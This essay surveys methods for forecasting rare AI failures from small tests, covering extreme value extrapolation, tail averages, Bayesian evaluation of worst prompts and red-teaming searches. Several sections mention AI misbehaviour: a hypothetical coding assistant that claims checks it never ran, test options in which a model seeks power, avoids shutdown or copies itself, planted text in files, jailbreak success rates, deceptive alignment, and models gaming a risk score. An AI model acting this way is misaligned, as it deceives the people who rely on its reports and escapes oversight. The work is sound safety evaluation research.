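All this assumes that nobody is choosing prompts to make the model fail. A quantile over ordinary use does not predict what a determined attacker will find. A quantile can still describe attacks by people who don't learn from the results, provided it is taken over a population of such attacks.

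### Extrapolating from a small test

A test of 1,000 prompts can't directly show Q(100,000), because it probably contains no prompt that bad. Jones and colleagues found a way to estimate it from the prompts that the test does contain. They use Q(n) to forecast worst-query risk, which is the highest p(x) among n prompts. They forecast the exceedance fraction for a threshold τ as 1/n′, where Q(n′) = τ. To forecast aggregate risk, they draw simulated values of p(x) from the test results and the extrapolated tail.

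They start by converting each p(x) to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p(x)),

with natural logarithms. This stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. A probability of 1 in 10 million has a score of −2.78, 1 in 10,000 has −2.22, 0.2 has −0.48 and 0.95 has 2.97. A higher probability always has a higher score, so the prompt at the 99th percentile of one is also at the 99th percentile of the other.

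The next step relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, an introductory post, compares its main theorem to the central limit theorem, which describes averages. If the maximum of n independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution as n grows, that distribution must belong to one family with three types. One is the Gumbel distribution, where the chance that the maximum is at most s is exp(−e^(−(s − μ)/β)), with μ and β constant. For large s, the chance of exceeding s is then close to e^(−(s − μ)/β), so its logarithm is close to −s/β + μ/β, a straight line in s. The upper tail of the individual draws has the same shape.

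Jones and colleagues use an analogy with training to explain why we might expect the scores of prompts to be of the Gumbel type, which the theorem doesn't establish. A language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power to train it, and picking the worst of n prompts is also a kind of optimisation, with n as the effort. This is a reason to try a straight line, but only experiments can show whether it works.

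Let S(ψ) be the fraction of prompts with a score above ψ. In the upper tail, the assumption is that

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. At the score that one prompt in n exceeds, which we can call Q_ψ(n), the fraction is 1/n. Substituting gives

log(1/n) = a Q_ψ(n) + b,

−log n = a Q_ψ(n) + b,

Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print log n − b in the last line, which does not follow from the line before. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a follow-up, use the version derived here. To turn the score back into a probability, the forecaster calculates

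Q(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n))).

Suppose a test of another model puts Q(100) at 1 in a million and Q(1,000) at 1 in 10,000. The scores are −2.63 and −2.22, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. For n = 100,000, the formula gives a score of −1.41, which is a probability of 1.7%. With the printed sign, it would give 99.6%.

The straight line also implies that the logarithm of Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in n. In this example the factor is two-thirds, so the successive exponents of ten are −6, −4, −2.67 and −1.78. Q(n) therefore rises quickly while it is small and more slowly as it approaches its upper limit of 1.

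Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting a line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. They treat the highest of 1,000 scores as the level that 1 prompt in 1,001 exceeds, the second highest as the level that 2 in 1,001 exceed, and so on. The other 990 scores matter only because they are lower, so an evaluator who has tested 1,000 prompts is forecasting from ten of them. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that extreme value methods generally work this way, with only a small fraction of the sample relevant to extrapolation.

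### Tests on misuse and on misaligned choices

For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues took 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out the answer to each question. The researchers treated 100, 500 or 1,000 of these prompts as the test and forecast the highest p(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and for the base version of each, before its training as an assistant.

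In most of these tests, p(x) was the probability of one particular harmful sentence. A computer can calculate this exactly in one step, without sampling any responses, but p(x) then excludes harmful answers that are worded differently.

The rival method, which Jones and colleagues call the log-normal method, assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, fits that distribution to every score in the test and calculates the expected maximum. In the table below, an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10, and an error of 2 means a factor of 100.

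| Forecast | Straight line, average error | Log-normal, average error |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest p(x) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: exceedance fraction | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest p(x) | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: highest p(x), if no test prompt passed 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Misaligned choices: exceedance fraction | 1.05 | 4.10 |

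An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but many of the probabilities were minute, on a scale running down to 10^−40. Predicting 10^−30 when the true value is 10^−32 has no practical importance. Overall, 72% of the straight-line forecasts of the highest p(x) were within a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues report 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

The log-normal method did worst on the exceedance fraction, typically missing by a factor of several thousand. A curve that fits the bulk of the data can be badly wrong in the tail. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* gives the example of human height, which follows a normal distribution only up to two or three standard deviations from the mean. Assuming a normal distribution throughout would lead someone to underestimate the height of the world's tallest person.

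For the misaligned-choice tests, which did not involve attacks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, each with a given tone. The same model then answered multiple-choice questions under these prompts. Each question had one misaligned option, in which the model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, and one option without such behaviour. p(x) was the probability that the model picked the misaligned option. The average absolute error in predicting the highest p(x) was 0.05 with the straight line and 0.12 with the log-normal method.

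This experiment is the closest to the 10,000 companies with their standing instructions, and its result is encouraging. But the advantage was smaller when no prompt in the test had led the model to prefer the misaligned option, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. In those cases the absolute errors were 0.14 and 0.18. When Jones and colleagues averaged p(x) over ten questions at a time, the two methods performed about equally. A model's choice between two options may also be a poor guide to what it does in open-ended work.

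A smaller experiment measured p(x) by sampling, as most evaluators would have to. Jones and colleagues collected at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts per question, and counted a response as harmful if it contained a key term. Forecasts of the highest p(x) were wrong by a factor of 1.5 on average, while assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst prompt in the test was wrong by a factor of three. When the highest rate rose from below 0.5 in the test to above 0.5 in deployment, the forecasts predicted this rise 75% of the time.

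### Why the forecasts run high

In the misuse tests, the straight-line forecast underestimated the actual highest p(x) 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to believe a model is safe to release. Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time. But by the calculation at the start of this section, a forecaster who knew Q(n) perfectly would underestimate the highest p(x) 63% of the time, so the 34% rate suggests that the estimates of Q(n) are too high.

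Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this to how the method places the ten points. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event. The score's true rarity varies by chance, but on a logarithmic scale it is rarer than that on average, and the gap is greatest for the top score. Scores therefore appear to climb faster with n than they do. The bias is always upward when the line uses ten points, and it grows the further the line is extended. A different rule for placing the points would remove the bias but not the random error.

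A forecast's bias toward caution isn't a dependable safety margin, because its size depends on the number of points, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. A developer who wants a margin would do better to remove the bias and then forecast Q(20n) instead of Q(n).

### When the forecast is far too low

Schwarzer and Niekum identify two other sources of error, both of which depend on the model. The tail may be curved instead of straight, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The test may also lack a rare kind of prompt that occurs in deployment, which makes the forecast too low.

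The invented assistant has this problem. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing no traps. In that case, the highest scores come from pressured prompts, and any line through them would put Q(10,000) at around 1 in 10,000, when the true value is 0.2. A better way of drawing the line would not help, because an assistant that handles traps perfectly would get the same scores on this test. The evaluator would need to test about 15,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one trap.

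Real prompts can produce the same failure. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and defined p(x) as the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with a small Qwen model, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of more than 60. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, but an error of that size is still striking for only an eightfold extrapolation.

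Whether forecasts are too high or too low depends on what the evaluator measures. Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were too high on average when they scored WildChat prompts with an automatic toxicity detector. They suggest that such scores approach an upper limit, so the true curve flattens while the forecast line keeps rising.

Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same population. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that if the two populations differ, even by an arbitrarily small amount on standard measures of overall difference, their values of Q(n) can be very different for large n. For example, a test that left out all traps would differ from the invented assistant's real use in only 1 prompt in 5,000, but its Q(10,000) would be 2,000 times too low.

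A forecaster can allow for some mismatch between the test and deployment. If, above any high level of p(x), prompts are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the test, then Q(n) in deployment is at most Q(ρn) in the test. Someone who thinks risky prompts could be ten times as common in deployment should therefore forecast Q(10n). This won't help with a kind of prompt that the test lacks entirely, because no finite ρ covers it.

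Longer extrapolations are also riskier, because the line has more room to bend and new kinds of prompt are more likely to appear. Jones and colleagues needed real data to check their forecasts against, so their experiments extrapolated at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 prompts to the 2.6 billion messages that ChatGPT handled daily in mid-2025 spans more than six orders of magnitude. Testing a million prompts would reduce the gap to about 3.4 orders of magnitude, close to what the experiments covered.

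Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error. In one experiment, the model's instructions contained a password it was not supposed to reveal, and about 1 prompt in 300 was an optimised attack. The training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six when the model was trained only to resist the attacks. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. Still, a developer who must make many forecasts from small tests might find it worthwhile to train a more predictable model.

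### Rewording a question

A single question can have a distribution of p(x), because people word it differently. Angell and colleagues tested this on 100 of their harmful requests by sampling 100 responses to each original request and 100 to the rewording they had estimated to be the riskiest of 25. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response.

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewording |
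|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

If 25 users ask the same question in their own words, without trying to trick the model, one of them may well get an answer that the other 24 would not. An evaluator who tests one wording per question samples only one point from each question's distribution over wordings, and will usually miss the upper end.

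Sampling repeatedly from the original wording also exposes failures, more in some models than in others. With 10,000 responses per request instead of one, the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 16.6% to 99.5% for the small Llama-3.2-1B. Llama-3.1-8B matched Qwen2.5-7B at one response per request but reached 74.0% at 10,000, about ten percentage points higher. The 10,000-response figures are close to the share of prompts with p(x) above roughly 1 in 10,000, which is an exceedance fraction with a very low threshold.

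Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk on new prompts, and they did it without a straight line. If φ(τ) is the exceedance fraction, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a p(x) above τ is

1 − (1 − φ(τ))^n.

They estimated φ(τ) as the share of test prompts above τ. Forecasts from a random 30% of their 7,725 rewordings closely matched the results on the other 70%. This was a somewhat easy test because, with 25 rewordings of each question and a random split, nearly every question would have appeared in both parts. The remaining 70% therefore mostly reworded questions already used to make the forecasts.

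The method also can't forecast anything worse than the worst prompt in the test. If none of the 2,300 or so test prompts is above τ, the estimate of φ(τ) is zero, and so is the forecast for any number of new prompts. But by the rule of three, such a test is compatible with a true fraction as high as 1 in 770, in which case at least one of the remaining 5,400 prompts would almost certainly be above τ. To forecast beyond the range of the test, one has to assume some shape for the tail, as Jones and colleagues did.

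The two approaches could be combined. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence because estimating p(x) by sampling would have taken too much compute. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer responses, which would make it easier to fit the straight line to the behaviour people care about.

### Artificial populations of prompts

A quantile or an exceedance fraction can be computed over a population of prompts that doesn't resemble real use. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method called RareTrap to assemble prompts from random numbers with a small language model. They then estimate how often a response wastes computing power by running to at least 20,000 tokens. This is an exceedance fraction with its threshold on response length instead of p(x).

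With the same population of prompts, the estimate was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high setting. Part of the difference may come from the provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude. Using a different small model to create the prompts could change an estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the estimate fell from 54.5% to 0.9%.

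Eshra and colleagues say their figures are controlled measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment, so multiplying the 1.3% by GPT-5.4's daily traffic would not give a sound estimate of daily cases. A forecaster could reasonably predict a RareTrap result, as long as the prediction names the small model that creates the prompts.

### Beyond the quantile

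A quantile depends only on where the worst prompts begin. For the invented assistant, Q(1,000), the 99.9th percentile, is 1 in 10,000. The average over the worst 0.1% of prompts is

(0.0002 × 0.2 + 0.0008 × 0.0001) / 0.001 ≈ 4%,

which is 400 times as high. If the assistant failed on traps 90% of the time instead of 20%, this tail average would rise to 18%, and Q(1,000) would not move.

Quantiles can also jump. The assistant's Q(n) is 1 in 10,000 for every n from 99 to 4,999, and 0.2 at 5,000. If traps made up 1 prompt in 5,100 instead of 1 in 5,000, Q(5,000) would fall 2,000-fold, although users would notice almost no change. The tail average over the worst 1 in 5,000 prompts would fall by only 2%.

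The tail average avoids both problems because it takes in every level beyond the quantile. For the worst fraction α of prompts, it is

T(α) = (1/α) ∫ Q(1/u) du, for u from 0 to α.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats the mean, a single quantile and the tail average as different weightings of the quantiles. The mean weights all quantiles equally, a single quantile gets all the weight when it is the statistic, and the tail average weights all quantiles beyond a chosen one equally.

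The tail average, T(α), is most informative alongside the overall average, A. Together they give the share of failures that come from the worst fraction α of prompts, which is αT(α)/A. With α at 0.1%, this share is 97.5% for the invented assistant, compared with 0.1% for an assistant that fails at the same rate on every prompt.

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, use the tail average as their main measure of social harm. They gave eleven models 901 prompts on sensitive subjects, had a panel of three models judge the severity of the responses, and averaged the combined score over the worst 5% of prompts. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the eleven models tested. Here are some of the results, where higher scores are worse.

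| Model | Mean | Average over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

Among the eleven models in Abhishek and colleagues' results, those with means within 10% of each other have tail averages within about 13%. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Ranking the models by tail average instead of by mean only makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap second and third place. For these models and prompts, the mean would have served almost as well. The case for a tail average is stronger when a few prompts cause most of the failures, and an evaluator has to look at the data to find out whether they do.

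A tail average is also harder to estimate than a quantile. A test of 10,000 prompts has only ten in its worst 0.1%. For the invented assistant, about two of those will be traps, but the number varies by chance, and each trap adds two percentage points to the estimate. The true value is 4%, but the estimate will be about 0% in 14% of tests and 6% or more in about a third, even if the evaluator knows each prompt's p(x) exactly. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) considers workflows in which each run takes several model calls, so repeating full runs many times is expensive. It proposes spending most of the budget on the steps that affect the tail average most.

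### Noise raises the highest measured rates

Luck inflates the highest measured p(x) in a test, just as it inflates the best score in a search over prompts. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a p(x) of exactly 5%, and the evaluator samples 20 responses to each. The chance that a given prompt fails at least five times is 0.26%. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0026)^1,000 ≈ 92%.

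The highest measured rate will therefore nearly always be 25% or more, and the measured 99th percentile will typically be 20%, even though both true values are 5%.

Extrapolation makes this worse. In a typical run of this test, the ten prompts with the highest measured rates might include three at 25% and seven at 20%. A straight line through those ten points puts Q(100,000) at about 47%. The evaluator would warn that the model fails nearly half the time on a few prompts, even though it fails equally often on every prompt.

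Jones and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their tests by using exact probabilities. Their experiment with sampled responses was exposed to it, and the good results there don't prove that the noise was harmless. Because they measured the test prompts and the deployment prompts in the same way, luck would have raised the highest rates in both.

Leaderboards have the same bias, because the top model got there partly by luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, when it listed 173 models. The two models tied for first scored 79.2%, which the researchers estimate was 0.9 percentage points too high. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimate that the top score was 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. The inflation is much larger in the example with 1,000 prompts because each measured rate is based on 20 responses instead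 of 500 tasks.

Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation by repeatedly drawing smaller sets of tasks from the same results, picking the winner on each set, and measuring how much its score on that set exceeds its score on all the tasks. With only 20 responses per prompt, there is little to redraw, so collecting new responses is simpler. If the evaluator collects 1,000 new responses to each of the ten prompts with the highest measured rates and ignores the old ones, the new rates will all be close to 5%.

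Fresh responses correct the estimated rates of the chosen prompts, but they can't show whether the evaluator chose the right ones. A prompt that fails one time in 100 has an 82% chance of showing no failures in 20 responses. If the worst prompts in a test fail at about that rate and each gets 20 responses, most of them will not make the shortlist, and an estimate based on the shortlist may be too low. Jones and colleagues suggest sampling in stages and dropping prompts as soon as they are unlikely to be among the worst. Most responses then come from prompts near the quantile, while every prompt still gets enough for its rate to show.

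## When should a prediction name the worst case?

The hypothetical coding assistant makes up a check on 20% of trap prompts, which are the worst prompts its users send. It also makes one up in 95% of its responses to one contrived text that no user sends. Averages and quantiles over real use give that text no weight. This is usually right, but not if someone has a reason to send the text or if the harm from a single failure would be irreversible.

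### The case for it

An average lets many good responses offset a bad one. That makes sense when a model claims checks it never ran, which a developer can find and correct, but not when it gives instructions that help someone make a weapon. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% chance that its model gives such instructions even once in a billion responses. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 billion clean responses. Nobody can run that test, but the developer can search for the prompts most likely to fail, fix them and search again.

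Attackers change how often each prompt occurs. Someone who wants faulty code approved could plant the contrived text in a file that the assistant will read. If one response in 10,000 involved the planted text, the assistant's average would rise from 4.1 to 13.6 in 100,000. A forecast based on last month's prompts would then be less than a third of the actual average.

Rare inputs can also become common without an attacker. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give this as a reason to care about behaviour too rare to show up in training. Suppose an update to a popular testing tool makes it print error messages that happen to resemble the contrived text. If those messages appeared in 1% of prompts, the assistant's average would rise to nearly 1 in 100. A worst-case search would have revealed this risk before the update, but the old average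 and quantiles would not.

### The case against it

Most contrived prompts never turn up in ordinary use, so a high failure rate on one is little evidence of what customers will experience. Anthropic, for example, says it tests agents in difficult simulated situations to find the most concerning actions a model might try, not to estimate how likely such situations are in the real world.

A worst case can also fail to distinguish between models, because a good search finds severe behaviour in nearly all of them. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to write readable prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour. These prompts had a 100% success rate on part of a standard set of harmful requests and an 85% success rate at making a model state falsehoods. Eshra and colleagues looked for extremely long or repetitive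 responses and found severe cases in all 12 models they tested, with as few as 200 queries. If every model has a worst case near the top of the scale, a forecaster who knows nothing about a model can probably still predict its worst case correctly.

The worst result found also depends on how many prompts were tried. Suppose one candidate prompt in 10,000 elicits the behaviour from a certain model. A tester who tries 1,000 candidates at random has about a 10% chance of finding one that does, while a tester who tries 100,000 is almost certain to. A developer that publishes only its worst result therefore looks safer if it tries fewer prompts.

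### Three claims that sound alike

"The worst case is 20%" could be a claim about a fixed list of prompts, about what a particular search will find, or about every prompt anyone could write. The table gives each value for the invented assistant.

| Claim | Formula | Value | Can an evaluator measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of a fixed list, such as the test with equal numbers of each class | max p(x) over the list | 0.2 | Yes, with enough responses per prompt |
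| Worst found by a stated search with a stated budget | max p(x) over the prompts tried | 0.95 | Yes, by running the search |
| Worst over all possible prompts | max p(x) over every x | at least 0.95 | No |

A single prompt can refute a claim about all prompts. Suppose a developer asserts that no prompt makes the assistant invent a check more than half the time, but a tester has found a contrived prompt that does so 95% of the time. The tester can collect 20 new responses to it. The chance that at least 15 contain an invented check is more than 99.9%, whereas it would be only 2% if the true rate were one half.

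No amount of sampling can confirm the developer's claim. The small models that Wu and Hilton studied have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 10^94 different prompts of 20 tokens. If a tester tried a billion of them at random and none exceeded the threshold, then by the rule of three, up to 3 in a billion could still exceed it, or about 10^85 prompts. A deliberate search is much better than random sampling at finding bad prompts, but it also leaves almost all prompts untried. Confirming the claim would require an argument from the model's internal workings that covers every prompt at once.

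A search result is measurable, but it may not be repeatable, because two runs of the same search can end on different prompts. The evaluator also needs fresh responses to whichever prompt a run returns. Two models' results are comparable only if both had the same search and budget.

### The worst prompt on a fixed list

On a fixed list, the uncertainty comes from having only a limited number of responses to each prompt. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, handle this with a separate probability distribution for each prompt. They work with pass rates, so the worst prompt is the one with the lowest rate. Let θ be a prompt's pass rate. Before testing, the evaluator describes their beliefs about θ with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose two parameters act like counts of past passes and failures. If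 the prior is Beta(a, b) and r of n responses pass, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is

Beta(a + r, b + n − r).

Suppose the invented assistant reports honestly in 16 of 20 responses to a trap prompt. An evaluator who starts with Beta(1, 1), under which every pass rate is equally likely, updates to Beta(17, 5). Its mean is 77%, and the true pass rate has a 90% probability of being between about 62% and 90%.

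With a posterior for each of M prompts, the evaluator can get one for any summary of the whole list. Kher and colleagues use three:

mean = (1/M) Σ θ_m,

minimum = the smallest θ_m,

count = the number of prompts with θ_m > ν, where ν is a chosen threshold.

The uncertainty in the mean and the minimum is estimated by drawing a value of θ for every prompt from its posterior, calculating the summary, and repeating this 10,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the summary is. The number of prompts above the threshold has an exact formula, because each prompt has a known probability of being above it.

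The extended 2026 version of their work covers four benchmarks. GAIA tests whether an agent can answer factual questions by searching the web, and GPT-5.4 nano attempted 27 of its questions. On MT-Bench, a judge model compared answers by GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to 80 prompts, and a "pass" meant that the judge preferred GPT-4o mini's answer. In the single run in the table, the model always chose the most likely next token instead of sampling randomly.

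| Summary | GAIA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in a single run | 17 of 27 (63%) | 41 of 80 (51%) |
| Mean pass rate | about 54% | about half |
| Prompts above the threshold | 6 of 27 above 90% | 23 of 80 above 75% |
| Minimum pass rate | near zero | near zero |

The agent passed an average of 17 GAIA questions but was reliable on only about six. The mean is accurate, but it includes many questions that the agent answers correctly on some attempts and not on others. A customer who read only the mean might expect the agent to answer 17 questions reliably.

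A count of prompts on MT-Bench shows that GPT-4o mini reliably wins on 23, and Kher and colleagues add that its rival reliably wins on about 20 others. A company whose work resembles either set of prompts should care which model it buys, even though the two models look interchangeable when compared by the mean. The minimum is of little use here, since it shows only that GPT-4o mini almost never wins on at least one prompt, which is unremarkable when two models are similar.

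The minimum matters much more on JailbreakBench, where a pass means refusing a harmful request. GPT-4o mini refused 95 of the 100 requests more than 95% of the time. Yet with 90% probability, it refused at least one request less than 2% of the time, and an attacker needs only one such request. In contrast, a low minimum can be good news for an agent that can try again. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, GPT-5.4 mini failed four of 15 tasks in a single run, but with 90% probability even its hardest task had a pass rate of at least 3%. If the agent can retry until the simulator reports success, it will eventually complete that task.

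The posterior for the minimum needs careful reading when the list is long. Suppose an evaluator collects 15 responses to each of 100 prompts and all 1,500 pass. Starting from Beta(1, 1), each prompt's posterior is Beta(16, 1), and the median estimate for the worst prompt's failure rate is the u that solves

[1 − (1 − u)^16]^100 = 0.5,

which is about 27%. The model has never failed, but the method suggests that it fails on some prompt more than a quarter of the time. The prior causes this by treating a 90% failure rate as no less plausible than a 1% one, separately for every prompt. With 1,000 clean responses per prompt, the estimate would fall to 0.5%. An alternative is a prior that learns from the other prompts, so that 99 clean ones make the hundredth look safer. Kher and colleagues leave this for future work.

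They also present a method that needs fewer responses. It updates the posteriors after each response, then tests the prompt expected to reduce uncertainty the most. It estimated the count with 43–44% fewer responses on the two agent benchmarks, and with less than half as many on MT-Bench. It needed just as many on JailbreakBench at the 95% threshold, because nearly every prompt behaved alike. These reductions apply to estimating the count, not the minimum. None of this can reveal a bad prompt that is missing from the list.

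### Estimating a trigger that nobody has found

Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often a model misbehaves when the inputs that cause it are too rare to find by sampling. Their work connects an average to a worst case through a short calculation. If A is the average of p(x) over some stated distribution, and a prompt x has weight w(x) in it, then w(x)p(x) can't be larger than A, so

p(x) ≤ A / w(x).

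A low enough average probability of a behaviour limits its probability on every prompt in the distribution, including prompts nobody has tried. For example, suppose a model always gives the same response to the same prompt, so the probability p(x) that prompt x triggers the behaviour is either 0 or 1. If the average of p(x) over a million equally likely prompts is below one in a million, none of them triggers the behaviour.

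Wu and Hilton suggest using this idea to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only when it recognises that it is in training. An evaluator would define a distribution that gives some probability to every input the model could receive after release, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough to exclude harmless accidents.

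Their experiments were far simpler, using three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. The behaviour was ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and measured the true rates on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found no examples.

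One approach searches for inputs that trigger the behaviour and corrects for the search with importance weights. Wu and Hilton built two versions. The simpler one samples individual tokens more often if they tend to raise the target's score. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours high-scoring inputs, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability of the target token without finding an input that triggers it. It records the model's internal activity just before the output on n ordinary inputs, splits each record into a part that pushes towards the target token and a remainder, and pairs every first part with every remainder. This gives n² artificial records, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 real ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target, and it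 is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

Both search methods did better than extrapolation, which did better than ordinary sampling. The simpler search worked best on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because some triggers are practically impossible to find. A model might compute a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code designed so that nobody can work backwards to the input. No search would find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

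A 2026 follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, weakens the case for search. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero, so before scoring they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a forecaster would not have. Without this adjustment, the search methods often estimate zero, while extrapolation tends to estimate too high.

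The follow-up adds a method that repeatedly keeps the internal states closest to producing the target token and creates variations of them. If one in ten states is kept at each of seven stages, the estimated probability is one in 10 million. This method beat all the earlier ones on the one- and four-layer models when over- and underestimates counted about equally. The older extrapolation method did better when underestimates counted much more, because it overestimated the probabilities. Some of the differences may be noise, since the true rate for a one-in-a-billion token was calculated from about four observed cases.

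These methods are far from supporting a worst-case prediction about a product. An input of 25 tokens, each drawn from 10,000 equally likely choices, has a probability of 10^−100. To rule out such a trigger, an evaluator would need a trustworthy estimate below that, but the experiments stopped at 10^−9. Extrapolating from ordinary inputs could also miss a mechanism that none of them activates, just as a test without traps misses the assistant's worst behaviour. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could filter out a single dangerous token, and that the behaviours people worry about involve long responses or actions in the world.

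A low estimate might be more useful as a training target. Ordinary adversarial training uses the bad inputs a search finds, but training a model to lower an extrapolated estimate could also affect triggers no search has found. In a proof of concept, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) used a second model to find bad responses and then made them less likely. This improved the trade-off between average performance and bad outputs, and gave some extra resistance to attacks.

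### Searching only among realistic prompts

A forecaster can limit the search for the worst case to prompts that people might plausibly send. This suits products whose users don't want to cause a failure. It would understate the risk from attackers, who don't care whether their prompts look natural.

In June 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced the propensity bound. 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce* describes it as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a criterion written in plain language. The lab trained agents to write realistic prompts that raise this bound for open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Some ordinary-seeming prompts led models to encourage self-harm.

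Bounds of this kind usually rest on an inequality. Let P(o | x) be the probability of response o to prompt x, and let q(o) be any set of weights on the bad responses that add up to 1. Then

log p(x) ≥ Σ q(o) log [P(o | x) / q(o)].

Suppose a prompt has two possible bad responses, with probabilities of 6 and 3 in 100,000. The true p(x) is 9 in 100,000, and equal weights give a lower bound of 8.5 in 100,000. The bound can guide a search for worse prompts even when failures are too rare to appear in a few samples, because it rises as bad responses become more likely. A high bound refutes a claim that the model is safe on that prompt, but a low bound doesn't show that the model is safe, since the weights may be poor or the search may have missed a worse prompt.

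Other researchers start from a harmless request and test small changes to it. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies computer-use agents, which operate software on a user's behalf. It collects 117 altered instructions that consistently led Claude 4.5 Haiku or Claude 4.5 Opus to act unsafely, although the original tasks had caused no harm. Human reviewers checked every case. The collection shows that small changes to an instruction can lead to unsafe behaviour, but it can't show how often they do, because the researchers kept only the instructions that did.

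In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of prompt that draw bad answers from a model, instead of individual prompts. A category is a short description, such as queries in Chinese about family roles. One model writes varied queries that fit the description, the target model answers them, and a trained scorer rates how badly each answer breaks a principle such as "The assistant should not be racist." The category's score is the average over its queries, so one unusual prompt can't dominate it. A filter steers the search away from queries that openly ask for bad behaviour.

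Rahn and colleagues tested seven models against 12 principles. One model was far more likely to predict that AI would come to rule humanity when a question about future technology was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. The researchers tracked the worst category found against the number of queries used. A claim about the worst case found with a limited number of queries needs this form. Both of their search methods found worse categories than random sampling for the same number of queries. A search that maximises a trained scorer's score may also succeed by finding the scorer's mistakes, so people should read some of the answers before anyone relies on the score.

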